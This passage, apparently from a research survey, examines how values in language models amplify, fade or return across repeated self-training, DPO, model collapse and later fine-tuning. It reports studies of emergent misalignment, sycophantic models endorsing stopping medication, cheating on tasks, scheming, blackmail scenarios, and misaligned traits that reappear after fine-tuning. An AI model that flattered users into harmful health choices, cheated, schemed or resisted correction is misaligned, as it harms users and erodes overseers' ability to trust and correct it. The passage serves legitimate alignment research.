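The trait must therefore score at least 15 points above the seed model in the fourth round or later. This definition counts a brief spike but misses a steady rise of 10 points, which could matter to a developer who plans many more rounds. The amplification score for survey answers, described earlier, instead compares a model with its training data.

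For SFT, Roe and colleagues restarted training each round and used models of up to 70 billion parameters. Amplification was rare and fragile. Belief in luck grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 responses per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 responses per round, and in other runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

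Sampling noise could explain why amplification appeared mainly in small datasets. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 will typically differ from half by about 9 percentage points, and the next model learns from that sample. In a sample of 1,000, the typical error is under 2 points.

Document training gave similar results. Roe and colleagues tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia on four models, because the other traits made little sense in documents. Only 12 of 270 trials met the definition of amplification. The clearest cases used 30 documents per round; with 50, the trait held steady or faded. Some cases of amplification recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so not all of them were due to chance.

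The SFT cases were harder to reproduce. With the same seed model and new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeat runs amplified the trait, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When the researchers also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. This probably overstates how fragile the effect is. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could raise the seed model's score from about 5 to 40, so many retrained seed models never acquired a trait to amplify.

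DPO was the exception, but only when the weights carried over.

| Training method | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest weights |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rare and fragile | Tested on hopelessness, with much the same result as restarting |
| Document training | 12 of 270 trials amplified | No clear amplification in the one model tested |
| DPO | Almost none | Strong for luck and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

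Neither carrying the weights over nor using DPO is therefore enough on its own to amplify a trait. The DPO results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so the evidence for the exception is much narrower than the evidence for the rule.

### Why preference optimisation differs

SFT moves a model towards the proportions in its data, so training on a predecessor's outputs doesn't strengthen a trait beyond the predecessor's level. Imperfect copying can only add noise or weaken the trait.

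In the DPO experiments, the chosen responses came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Any trait that the newest model shows more often than the original therefore appears more often in the chosen responses. Training strengthens the trait, so the next round's pairs differ even more. The trait also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back, because that model still showed less of it than its successor.

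A simplified example shows why the starting point of each round matters. Suppose the original model gives a superstitious answer 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19, and one short round of DPO doubles the odds. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the odds after five rounds are 32 to 19, or about 63%. If each round starts from the original model, the odds double only once, and the rate stays near 10% however many rounds there are.

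The doubling depends on the rounds being short. Blank and colleagues' result on DPO rewards, given earlier, implies that a round trained to convergence would produce

$$\pi_j(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_{j-1}$ is the newest one, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is whichever of the two the round starts from. Measured in log-odds, the distance from the original model would then grow by a factor of $1 + 1/\beta$ per round when continuing and $1/\beta$ when restarting. With $\beta = 0.1$ these factors are 11 and 10, so restarting would hardly help.

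In their main DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues trained on at most 160 pairs per round and used each pair once, so training stopped far from convergence. Even with 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, restarting allowed only a small rise, which stopped after the second round. Restarting clearly worked at this scale, but the calculation gives some reason to test it again before relying on it in a much longer run.

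The continuing runs also showed almost no trait at first, because the first round of DPO barely changed the score. A developer who checks only the first model could easily conclude that the training had done nothing.

### Amplification and coherence

When training amplified a trait, the model's writing usually got worse. After SFT on belief in luck, one model scored close to the maximum for the trait, but its answers were mostly rows of lucky emojis. Amplified hopelessness produced repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this trade-off as a natural safeguard, because nobody would release a model that writes so poorly.

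Their own sycophancy results weaken this argument. In the runs where SFT amplified sycophancy, the models kept repeating stock praise but remained fluent, which makes such models dangerous. They endorsed stopping medication and replacing surgery with essential oils, and never advised against either.

Continuing DPO also avoided much of the trade-off. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became very short by the fourth round in the example the researchers examined. In the runs where the trait grew, the number of plausible next words at each step also rose at first, so the model wasn't just repeating a few stock answers. Coherence fell sharply in only three of the runs on belief in luck, all with a small $\beta$ and at least 120 pairs per round. A developer could avoid those settings and still amplify the trait.

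### Leanings the model already had

Earlier work had found steady growth in political bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split evenly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained each later generation on articles that the previous one had written, and used a classifier to label the articles' politics. GPT-2's articles were 46.8% right-leaning before fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the real articles. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off.

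The apparent conflict with Roe and colleagues' result may arise because they implanted traits that the original model lacked, whereas GPT-2 already leaned away from the left. The theory of iterated learning, first developed to explain how languages change as people pass them on, predicts different outcomes for the two cases. If each learner learns from the previous learner's output, beliefs drift towards what the learners were inclined to believe at the start. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this theory to language models. As Guo and colleagues summarise the result, repeated self-training strengthens a model's prior biases, provided that its learning approximates Bayesian inference.

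A rough version of the idea fits in one line. Let $p_j$ be the share of answers that show a trait in round $j$, $p_0$ the original model's share, and $w$ the pull of the original model's habits in each round:

$$p_{j+1} = (1-w)\,p_j + w\,p_0.$$

Suppose the original model shows a trait in 2% of answers, the seed model shows it in 80%, and $w$ is 0.2. After ten rounds, the share falls to about 10%. Under the same equation, a lean that the original model had returns if the first training set suppressed it. Repeated training would then weaken the values developers deliberately added, not maintain them.

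The equation can't explain why GPT-2 went past its original 46.8%. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues always had the model generate the most probable continuation. A model that slightly favors one framing then uses it every time, which exaggerates the preference in the next training set. The measurements are also less reliable in later generations, because the classifier was trained on human journalism and the generated text became repetitive and eventually incoherent.

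Repeated training has shifted other leanings in different directions. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained small models repeatedly on political tweets, and the share of politically neutral tweets rose over the generations.

#### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared how restarting and continuing affect a bias that models commonly pick up in pretraining. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it had written itself, for five rounds. They mainly measured the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identifies a person's profession.

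| How the model wrote biographies | Weights | Gap after human data | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the opening of a real one | Continuing | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Continuing the opening of a real one | Restarting | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| From three real examples | Continuing | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| From three real examples | Restarting | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

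Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows in both variants, and more strongly when the weights carry over. The first half of the table supports this, but the second half shows the reverse by round 5. When the model continued real openings and restarted each round, nearly all the increase in bias came in the first round, so the pattern is closer to a single jump than to compounding.

They also argue that the bias appears before the model visibly deteriorates, since its perplexity (how unpredictable it finds a text, so lower is better) kept falling. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and it fell partly because the synthetic text became more predictable. The deterioration was visible on MMLU, an ordinary ability test. When the weights carried over from one round to the next, accuracy dropped from 42% to 32% in one case and to 25% in the other, which is no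 better than guessing.

#### A hidden preference over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the subliminal learning experiments described earlier across ten generations of models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences generated by its predecessor.

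The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Most of the drop came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the filter kept most of their data, so an average chain might lose the trait sooner.

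When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction that the owl training had produced. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A model can therefore score zero because the test conditions hide a trait it still has.

### Model collapse

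A related worry is model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known in 2023. They defined early collapse as the stage when a model loses rare kinds of text, and late collapse as the stage when its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Early collapse matters for values because minority positions appear rarely in a model's outputs. If 1% of a model's answers take a certain position, a random sample of 100 answers will leave out that position about 37% of the time. The next model then has no examples of the position to learn from, and when training restarts from the original model, the position can return only through that model's existing tendencies.

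Later work has narrowed the claim considerably. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They point out that many alarming results come from deleting all earlier data after each round, which developers have no reason to do. They still consider the loss of rare data a real threat. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping the old data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as real data's share of the total approaches zero. It also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in networks of models that learn from each other, a model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if its sources are stable.

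Training a model on its own unfiltered output can help for a while. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on text it had generated without any prompt, and the model improved at reasoning, mathematics and code. A small Llama model trained the same way gained little and got worse at code.

Some rapid collapse is a software artefact. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces it to the random seed in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. If all requests share one seed, the same random draws determine the wording of every response, and unrelated texts end up with the same phrases. Training makes those phrases more probable, and reusing the seed in the next round favours them again. In one model, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. When the shared seed changed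 each round, the share fell only to about 0.95.

When every request had its own seed, five of the eight models drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent even though their word sequences stayed varied. The artefact explains the fast loss of variety in these experiments but not every kind of deterioration.

Preventing collapse doesn't necessarily stop a bias from growing. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that bias could increase without any sampling error, which is the main cause of collapse. Their experiments with real data, described below, suggest the same thing.

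### Safeguards

These experiments are much simpler than commercial training. The models are mostly small, many of the traits are implanted, the datasets are tiny by industry standards, and no live users took part. The DPO experiments assume that users always prefer the newest model's answers, but real users might tire of an extreme trait, or might reward agreement more consistently than in the simulation. The safeguards below are still worth adopting because they are inexpensive.

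For DPO, the best-supported approach is to restart each round from a fixed checkpoint. A developer who collects fresh user preferences for each version can train the same post-SFT model on the new pairs every time. If that is impractical, Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of consecutive DPO rounds. Relying on $\beta$ alone is risky. In their continuing runs, the reference model was the previous round's model, so the penalty limited the change in each round but not the total change. The developer should also measure the divergence from the original checkpoint.

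Outside data helps if it has the right balance of political positions. When Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth generation. When they kept all the earlier datasets, it was 42.7%. They then repeated the experiment using only centrist articles as the real data. Keeping 10% of these prevented the text from deteriorating, but centrist output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The added examples should therefore have the mix of positions that the developer wants, which can be checked with the same stance classifier used for any other dataset.

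Data from other models may partly substitute for human text. Schaffelder and Gatt found that, after a single round of fine-tuning, models trained on responses from several sources predicted human writing better than models trained on responses from one source. Selecting the data can help too. In a ten-generation experiment, Guo and colleagues preserved the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning by keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of meaning, but not by keeping a random 70%. However, a quality filter can also favor certain political or moral views, and in a loop it does so every round.

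Researchers should ask the same value questions in every round and compare the answers with the original model's as well as the previous round's. If a score rose three points in each of ten rounds, each rise would look like noise, but the total would be 30 points. Roe and colleagues recommend watching for traits that human raters tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

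Developers should measure coherence in more than one way. Average sentence length revealed a decline that barely showed up in the judge's score, and a count of repeated phrases would reveal the seed problem. Perplexity on the model's own output is a poor choice because it can improve as the text gets more repetitive. If a trait grows, the developer should rerun the chain with new random seeds, and once more with a retrained seed model, before deciding whether the training method or an unlucky sample caused the growth.

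## Testing whether a value survives further training

Value training is rarely the last training a model gets. Its developer may then train it for coding or reasoning, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. A score measured right after value training therefore applies to a model that few people will use. Published results on how well values last disagree, partly because researchers have applied very different kinds and amounts of later training.

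### A retention test

A persistence test needs a known amount, or dose, of later training and an untreated model that goes through the same dose:

1. Train one copy of the model on the value data, and keep a second copy, the control, untreated.
2. Ask both copies the same value questions.
3. Give both copies the same later training, with the same examples, learning rate and number of passes.
4. Ask both copies the questions again, with the same sampling settings and the same judge.

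Suppose that value training raises a model's score from 0.30 to 0.80, and that later training lowers it to 0.60. The control starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.35. If $T$ is the treated model's score and $C$ the control's, the share of the gain that remains is

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.35}{0.80 - 0.30} = 0.5.$$

Half the gain remains. Without the control, the result would have been 60%, because it would have included an increase that the later training produces by itself. This ratio is an illustration, not a standard measure, and few published studies report all four scores.

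Further training can change a control model's score too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, ordinary instruction tuning raised an untreated base model's score on a test of compassion towards animals from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, probably because the model became better at answering questions.

The ratio is also noisier than the scores behind it. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. When the original gain is small, the ratio means very little. It can also fall either because the treated model loses the value or because the control gains it, so anyone reporting the ratio should give the four scores as well.

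The description of the further training should include the number of examples, the learning rate and whether the training changed all the weights or only a small added set. It should also show that the model learned the new task, because a learning rate too low to teach a model chemistry, for example, will probably leave its values unchanged too.

### Unrelated training

The largest test used models that were exposed to the value during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Roughly 1% of one version's data, about 5.5 billion tokens, consisted of model-written documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted well. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official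 specification or to the model's own aims.

The version with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the version with ordinary data. The difference was nearly as large on textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents (6% and 40%).

All the versions then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Under a system prompt that described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the treated model's rate was then 9% and the control's was 34%. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, mostly because the control improved. The treated model's rate changed little, though it rose slightly in some settings. The comparison is rough, since the prompts used before and after post-training may not have matched.

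Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. Every version stayed near the misalignment rate it had at the end of post-training. This was a large amount of training, but it included multiple-choice questions the models had already practised on. The test was also multiple-choice, so the training may have helped keep the models familiar with its format. Cost also limited the researchers to one run per version.

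An unwanted value did not last in the same way. A version trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, but after post-training it did so less often than the version trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target a behaviour more easily if the model learned it early.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found more damage from training on unrelated data. They had a model write short first-person reflections based on a constitution, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents of a 3-billion-parameter model. Other versions were trained on the reflections only in midtraining, or not at all. After SFT, the researchers trained every version on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores on constitution questions and moral dilemmas fell for all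 of them, although the versions trained on reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. In one test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version.

Some of the fall in the value scores may be due to format. The chemistry-trained models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers scored them differently, by starting the answer for them.

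Minder and colleagues also repeated the chemistry training with 3,000 safety examples from the earlier SFT data mixed in, equal to 5% of the chemistry set. This brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% and restored most of the lost value scores. Replaying old data adds little training and is worth doing, but it trains the value again, so it doesn't show that the value lasts by itself. A persistence test should run the later training both with and without replay.

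*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports the clearest loss of a value under further training. It trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on documents that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible, and another on questions and answers with a similar message. It then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data.

| Ordinary instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
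|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, the document-trained model's score rose, but its advantage over the comparison model disappeared. Someone tracking only the document-trained model might have concluded that its compassion was recovering. The comparison model had also trained on animal data, so these figures measure how long the documents' advantage lasted, not how much compassion remained relative to an untreated model.

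The paper suggests that its result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because its model had already learned to chat before it was trained on the documents, while they started with a base model. This can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also greatly reduced compassion in another of the paper's experiments, which started with a base model. Another possible reason is the amount of value data, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens. They also trained all the weights instead of a small added set.

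The subject of the later data also seems to matter. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compared two kinds of SFT on models that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining. General helpfulness data lowered compassion to 1.12 standard deviations below the untrained base model. After coding data, the score did not differ significantly from the base model's. Coding data evidently reduced compassion less, but the model may still have lost most of what it gained in midtraining.

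*Helpfulness Hurts* attributes the difference to overlap: helpfulness data trains a model to give opinions and judge what people should do, so it probably changes the same internal representations that the value depends on. This explanation fits the durability that Tice and colleagues found under Python training. It fits the chemistry result less well, although training that leaves a model unable to answer with a letter is probably strong enough to damage almost anything the model has learned. Developers should therefore test a value's durability with the kind of data the model will be trained on next.

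#### When and how to add the value

Researchers also disagree on whether a value has to be present from the start of pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, those models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on such documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections only in midtraining helped models resist harmful requests but did not improve their choices in moral dilemmas. Starting early also mattered more in their larger models. Perhaps late training is enough when the documents resemble the test, as they did for Tice and colleagues, while broader principles take longer to learn.

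Minder and colleagues found that the early reflections affected moral choices only when the SFT responses showed the same character. When the SFT data used ordinary chatbot responses to the same prompts, the finished assistant lacked much of the benefit. The remedy would be to rewrite the SFT responses, not to add more documents to pretraining, even though the loss would look like poor persistence.

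Customers who fine-tune someone else's model usually have no access to its earlier data, so they can't replay it, but they can choose their own examples more carefully. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each of 15,000 harmless examples would change a model's weights, then trained on 3,000 of them at a time. Training on the examples with the strongest effect raised the success rate of harmful requests to a Qwen model from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples near the median raised it only to 5.8%. Many of the damaging examples called for very short answers, which clashed with the model's habit of answering at length.

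The examples with the weakest effect preserved safety best, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with examples near the median. These results concern safety behaviour such as refusals and may not carry over to stated opinions, which Bach and colleagues did not test.

### Opposing data

Later data can also contradict the value directly. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, making 2% of the later data conflicting examples was enough to change which crew a model chose. Experiments with political opinions show that the effect of opposing data also depends on the training method.

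A second round of SFT on balanced answers removed the political leanings of the Llama models described earlier. When Liu and colleagues used DPO on a balanced mix instead, each model stayed close to where it had started. A strongly partisan model returned to equal agreement with both parties only when a clear majority of the answers in the DPO data came from the other party.

A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose that a question has two answers, and that a share $p$ of the preference pairs marks the first as chosen. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the first answer above the reference model's. The DPO loss for this question is

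$$\ell(h) = -p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, or

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With balanced pairs, $p$ is 0.5 and $h$ is zero, so the optimum is the reference model itself, whatever its leaning. The SFT loss on the same mix is lowest at equal probabilities, wherever the model starts. Balanced preference data is therefore a poor way to remove a leaning, but it is also less likely to erode a value that a developer wants to keep.

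Models that had gone through GRPO could be even harder to correct. For some starting points, no mix of answers restored equal agreement. The starting preference had the most influence when GRPO followed DPO. If a model gives the Republican answer every time, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, which probably explains why the most partisan models hardly changed.

#### Earlier preferences under later ones

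Liu and colleagues then tested whether models with similar final leanings were equally easy to change. In one test, they fine-tuned each model on answers from the party it disagreed with. In another, they scaled down the weight changes from the model's last training stage. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the other party.

| First leaning and final leaning | Opposing fine-tuning, after two stages | Opposing fine-tuning, after three stages | Last change scaled down, after two stages | Last change scaled down, after three stages |
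|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, still Republican | 20% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Democratic, still Democratic | 26% | 28% | 1% | 6% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 37% | 83% | 59% | 57% |
| Democratic, then Republican | 35% | 62% | 48% | 21% |

A leaning that contradicted an earlier one was easier to reverse. Weakening the last training stage often brought the old answers back, so that stage had evidently hidden the earlier preference without removing it. A developer can't detect this from the agreement score alone, and may not know the training history of a model received from someone else. The results come from one model and one political division, and the sensitivity to the order of the answer options applies here too.

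### Harmful fine-tuning and hostile prompts

Some later training aims to make a model behave badly, or does so as a side effect. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reported a form of value training that seemed to offer some protection against this. The researchers had a language model write realistic conversations, each designed to test one of 15 traits in one of 12 domains. The traits included truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and the domains included health, law and engineering. In a conversation about medication, for example, a good response might plan a safe withdrawal. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the response.

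These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard data. A baseline model used the same amount of compute but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

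Two further runs tested whether the gains depended on overlap between training and test subjects. A model trained only on the health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for instance, was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. A model trained on everything except health and science still improved on health evaluations.

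The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. Synthetic prompts about ethical situations may do little unless the judge's criteria include the value.

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Refusals don't account for most of the gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered.

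#### Hostile prompts

To test persistence without further training, the researchers placed a persona description before each conversation. One persona gave careless and misleading medical guidance, and another produced disallowed responses about mental health. A third gave careful medical guidance, to test whether the model would still follow good instructions. The scores are averages over five health and mental health evaluations, and higher is better.

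| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| Disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |
| Careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |

The trait-trained model's lead more than tripled under the harmful personas, and the model responded to the helpful persona about as much as the baseline did. An ordinary test would have greatly understated the training's effect. Both models were trained with the same amount of compute, so extra training can't explain the difference. But the tests covered only health, a subject included in the trait training.

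#### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. This training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The table shows how much each model's score fell, and higher scores are again better.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
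|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. The comparison has a serious weakness because the other model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, and any long run of it might have given the same protection. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning that rewards misbehaviour, mistakenly says this baseline used the same compute. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that it can't isolate the effect of the trait data. Repeating the fine-tuning on their compute-matched baseline would largely settle whether the trait data gave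 the protection.

Tice and colleagues got the opposite result with values from pretraining. They fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and every model became broadly misaligned. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs was no more resistant than the others, despite its much better starting score. So a value that survives hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless training may still be lost after training on a narrow harmful dataset. The two studies differ in model size, training stage and evaluations, any of which could explain why only one found a protective effect.

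### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often comes last, so it determines how much of a value remains in the released model. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, each followed by a different kind of SFT, which was either general, on harmless behaviour, or on questions about the model's own values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

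The researchers tested the models throughout the run on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, on questions about the constitution, and on a lighter version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. The advantage from the documents and the high-quality SFT persisted, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it combined well with the reinforcement learning. The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, mentioned earlier, came before this stage, so it measures only the initial gain.

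Rewarding harmless behaviour pushes the baseline in the same direction as the documents do, so this run was a good test of whether the baseline would catch up. It was a weaker test of whether reinforcement learning can erode a value, because testing that would require rewards that are unrelated to the value or conflict with it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

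*It's Just a Small Weapon* describes the wider evidence as mixed. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training against scheming, or the covert pursuit of unapproved goals, weakened only slightly under later training for ability. Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that later training for ability removed some effects of alignment midtraining. Another study used documents that presented cheating on tasks as acceptable, to try to keep cheating from leading to wider misconduct, but this failed once a model learned to cheat.

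In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compassion for animals survived reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored general helpfulness. Reinforcement learning weakened it much less than SFT did, perhaps because reinforcement learning adjusts responses the model already gives, while SFT teaches the model to imitate responses from another source. In OLMo 3, reinforcement learning also changed the ranking of values less than SFT or DPO did.

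These runs are small by commercial standards. Minder and colleagues point out that some companies now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they consider it an open question whether the character their models learned would survive that much reinforcement learning. A developer planning a long run should therefore repeat the value tests during it and not rely on results from short ones.

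### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers one explanation for fading values. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining when it is trained further. The paper treats a model as a text compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. It then uses how well the model compresses a dataset to measure how much of it the model has retained.

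The central claim is that further training disturbs this compression in inverse proportion to a dataset's size. In rough form,

$$\frac{\Delta\gamma_{\text{align}}}{\Delta\gamma_{\text{pre}}} \approx \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}|},$$

where $\gamma$ is the normalised compression rate for the alignment or pretraining data, $\Delta\gamma$ is the size of its change, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much. In the paper's experiments, the effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. The derivation relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments did not follow models through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

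Bach and colleagues found some support for this account. They measured how far their fine-tuned models diverged from the original pretrained and aligned models. A Qwen model trained on the examples with the strongest effect on the weights was closer to the pretrained model than one trained on examples with a near-median effect (0.14 against 0.18), and further from the aligned model (0.25 against 0.17). The strongest examples also tended to push some of the final layer's weights back towards their pretrained values, but the correlations were modest, and Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

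Tice and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. The most informative case is their model with ordinary pretraining data. Post-training had made it less misaligned, so an elastic model should have drifted back towards its original 45% during the 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice training, but it did not. The version with documents about well-behaved AIs is a weaker test, because its good behaviour came from pretraining and an elastic model would keep it.

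Elasticity may therefore describe some kinds of later training better than others. Python exercises might not affect how a model answers questions about AI behaviour. The post-training in this experiment also used a large amount of data, about 4 billion tokens of SFT, and the theory predicts that training on small datasets is forgotten fastest. It would therefore predict much faster forgetting after training on a few thousand examples about animals.

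#### A trace that outlasts the score

A more recent theory explains both why values fade and why they can return. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study how SFT changes the probability $s$ that a model's response shows a given value. Let $a$ be the distribution of the model's next token in responses that show the value, $b$ the distribution in responses that don't, and $t$ the distribution in the new training data. If one ignores how training on one context affects others, the change is roughly

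$$\Delta s \;\propto\; s(1-s)\Big[(a-b)\cdot t \;-\; (a-b)\cdot\big(s\,a+(1-s)\,b\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive when the training data is more similar to responses with the value than to those without it. The subtracted term gives the rebound force, which usually works against whichever kind of response the model currently prefers. The formula does not include pretraining, so this rebound differs from the elastic pull in the 2024 theory.

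The rebound is stronger when the model expresses the value in fewer ways. Suppose $s$ is 0.9, the two kinds of response share no opening words, and responses without the value are spread evenly over ten opening words. If all responses with the value start with the same word, the rebound is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten opening words, it is −0.08.

Experiments with Llama and Gemma models matched this prediction. Models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned it from varied responses, even when the later training data was ordinary instructions. Teaching a value with varied responses should therefore help it last.

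Huang and colleagues then tested whether anything remains of a value after it has apparently gone. They trained models on safe responses for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until the safety score returned to near its original level. When retrained on the safe responses, the models that had first been trained on them for longer relearned faster. The same happened with misaligned behaviour and with positive or negative film reviews, each over three random seeds. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this, because the models had similar scores when the retraining began.

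The researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments show only that the theory's predictions hold. The theory also covers only SFT with limited data. Still, the result fits the political experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which old preferences returned once the last stage was weakened. The result also applies to values a developer wanted to remove. Misaligned behaviour that has disappeared after corrective training may return after only a few steps of harmful fine-tuning.

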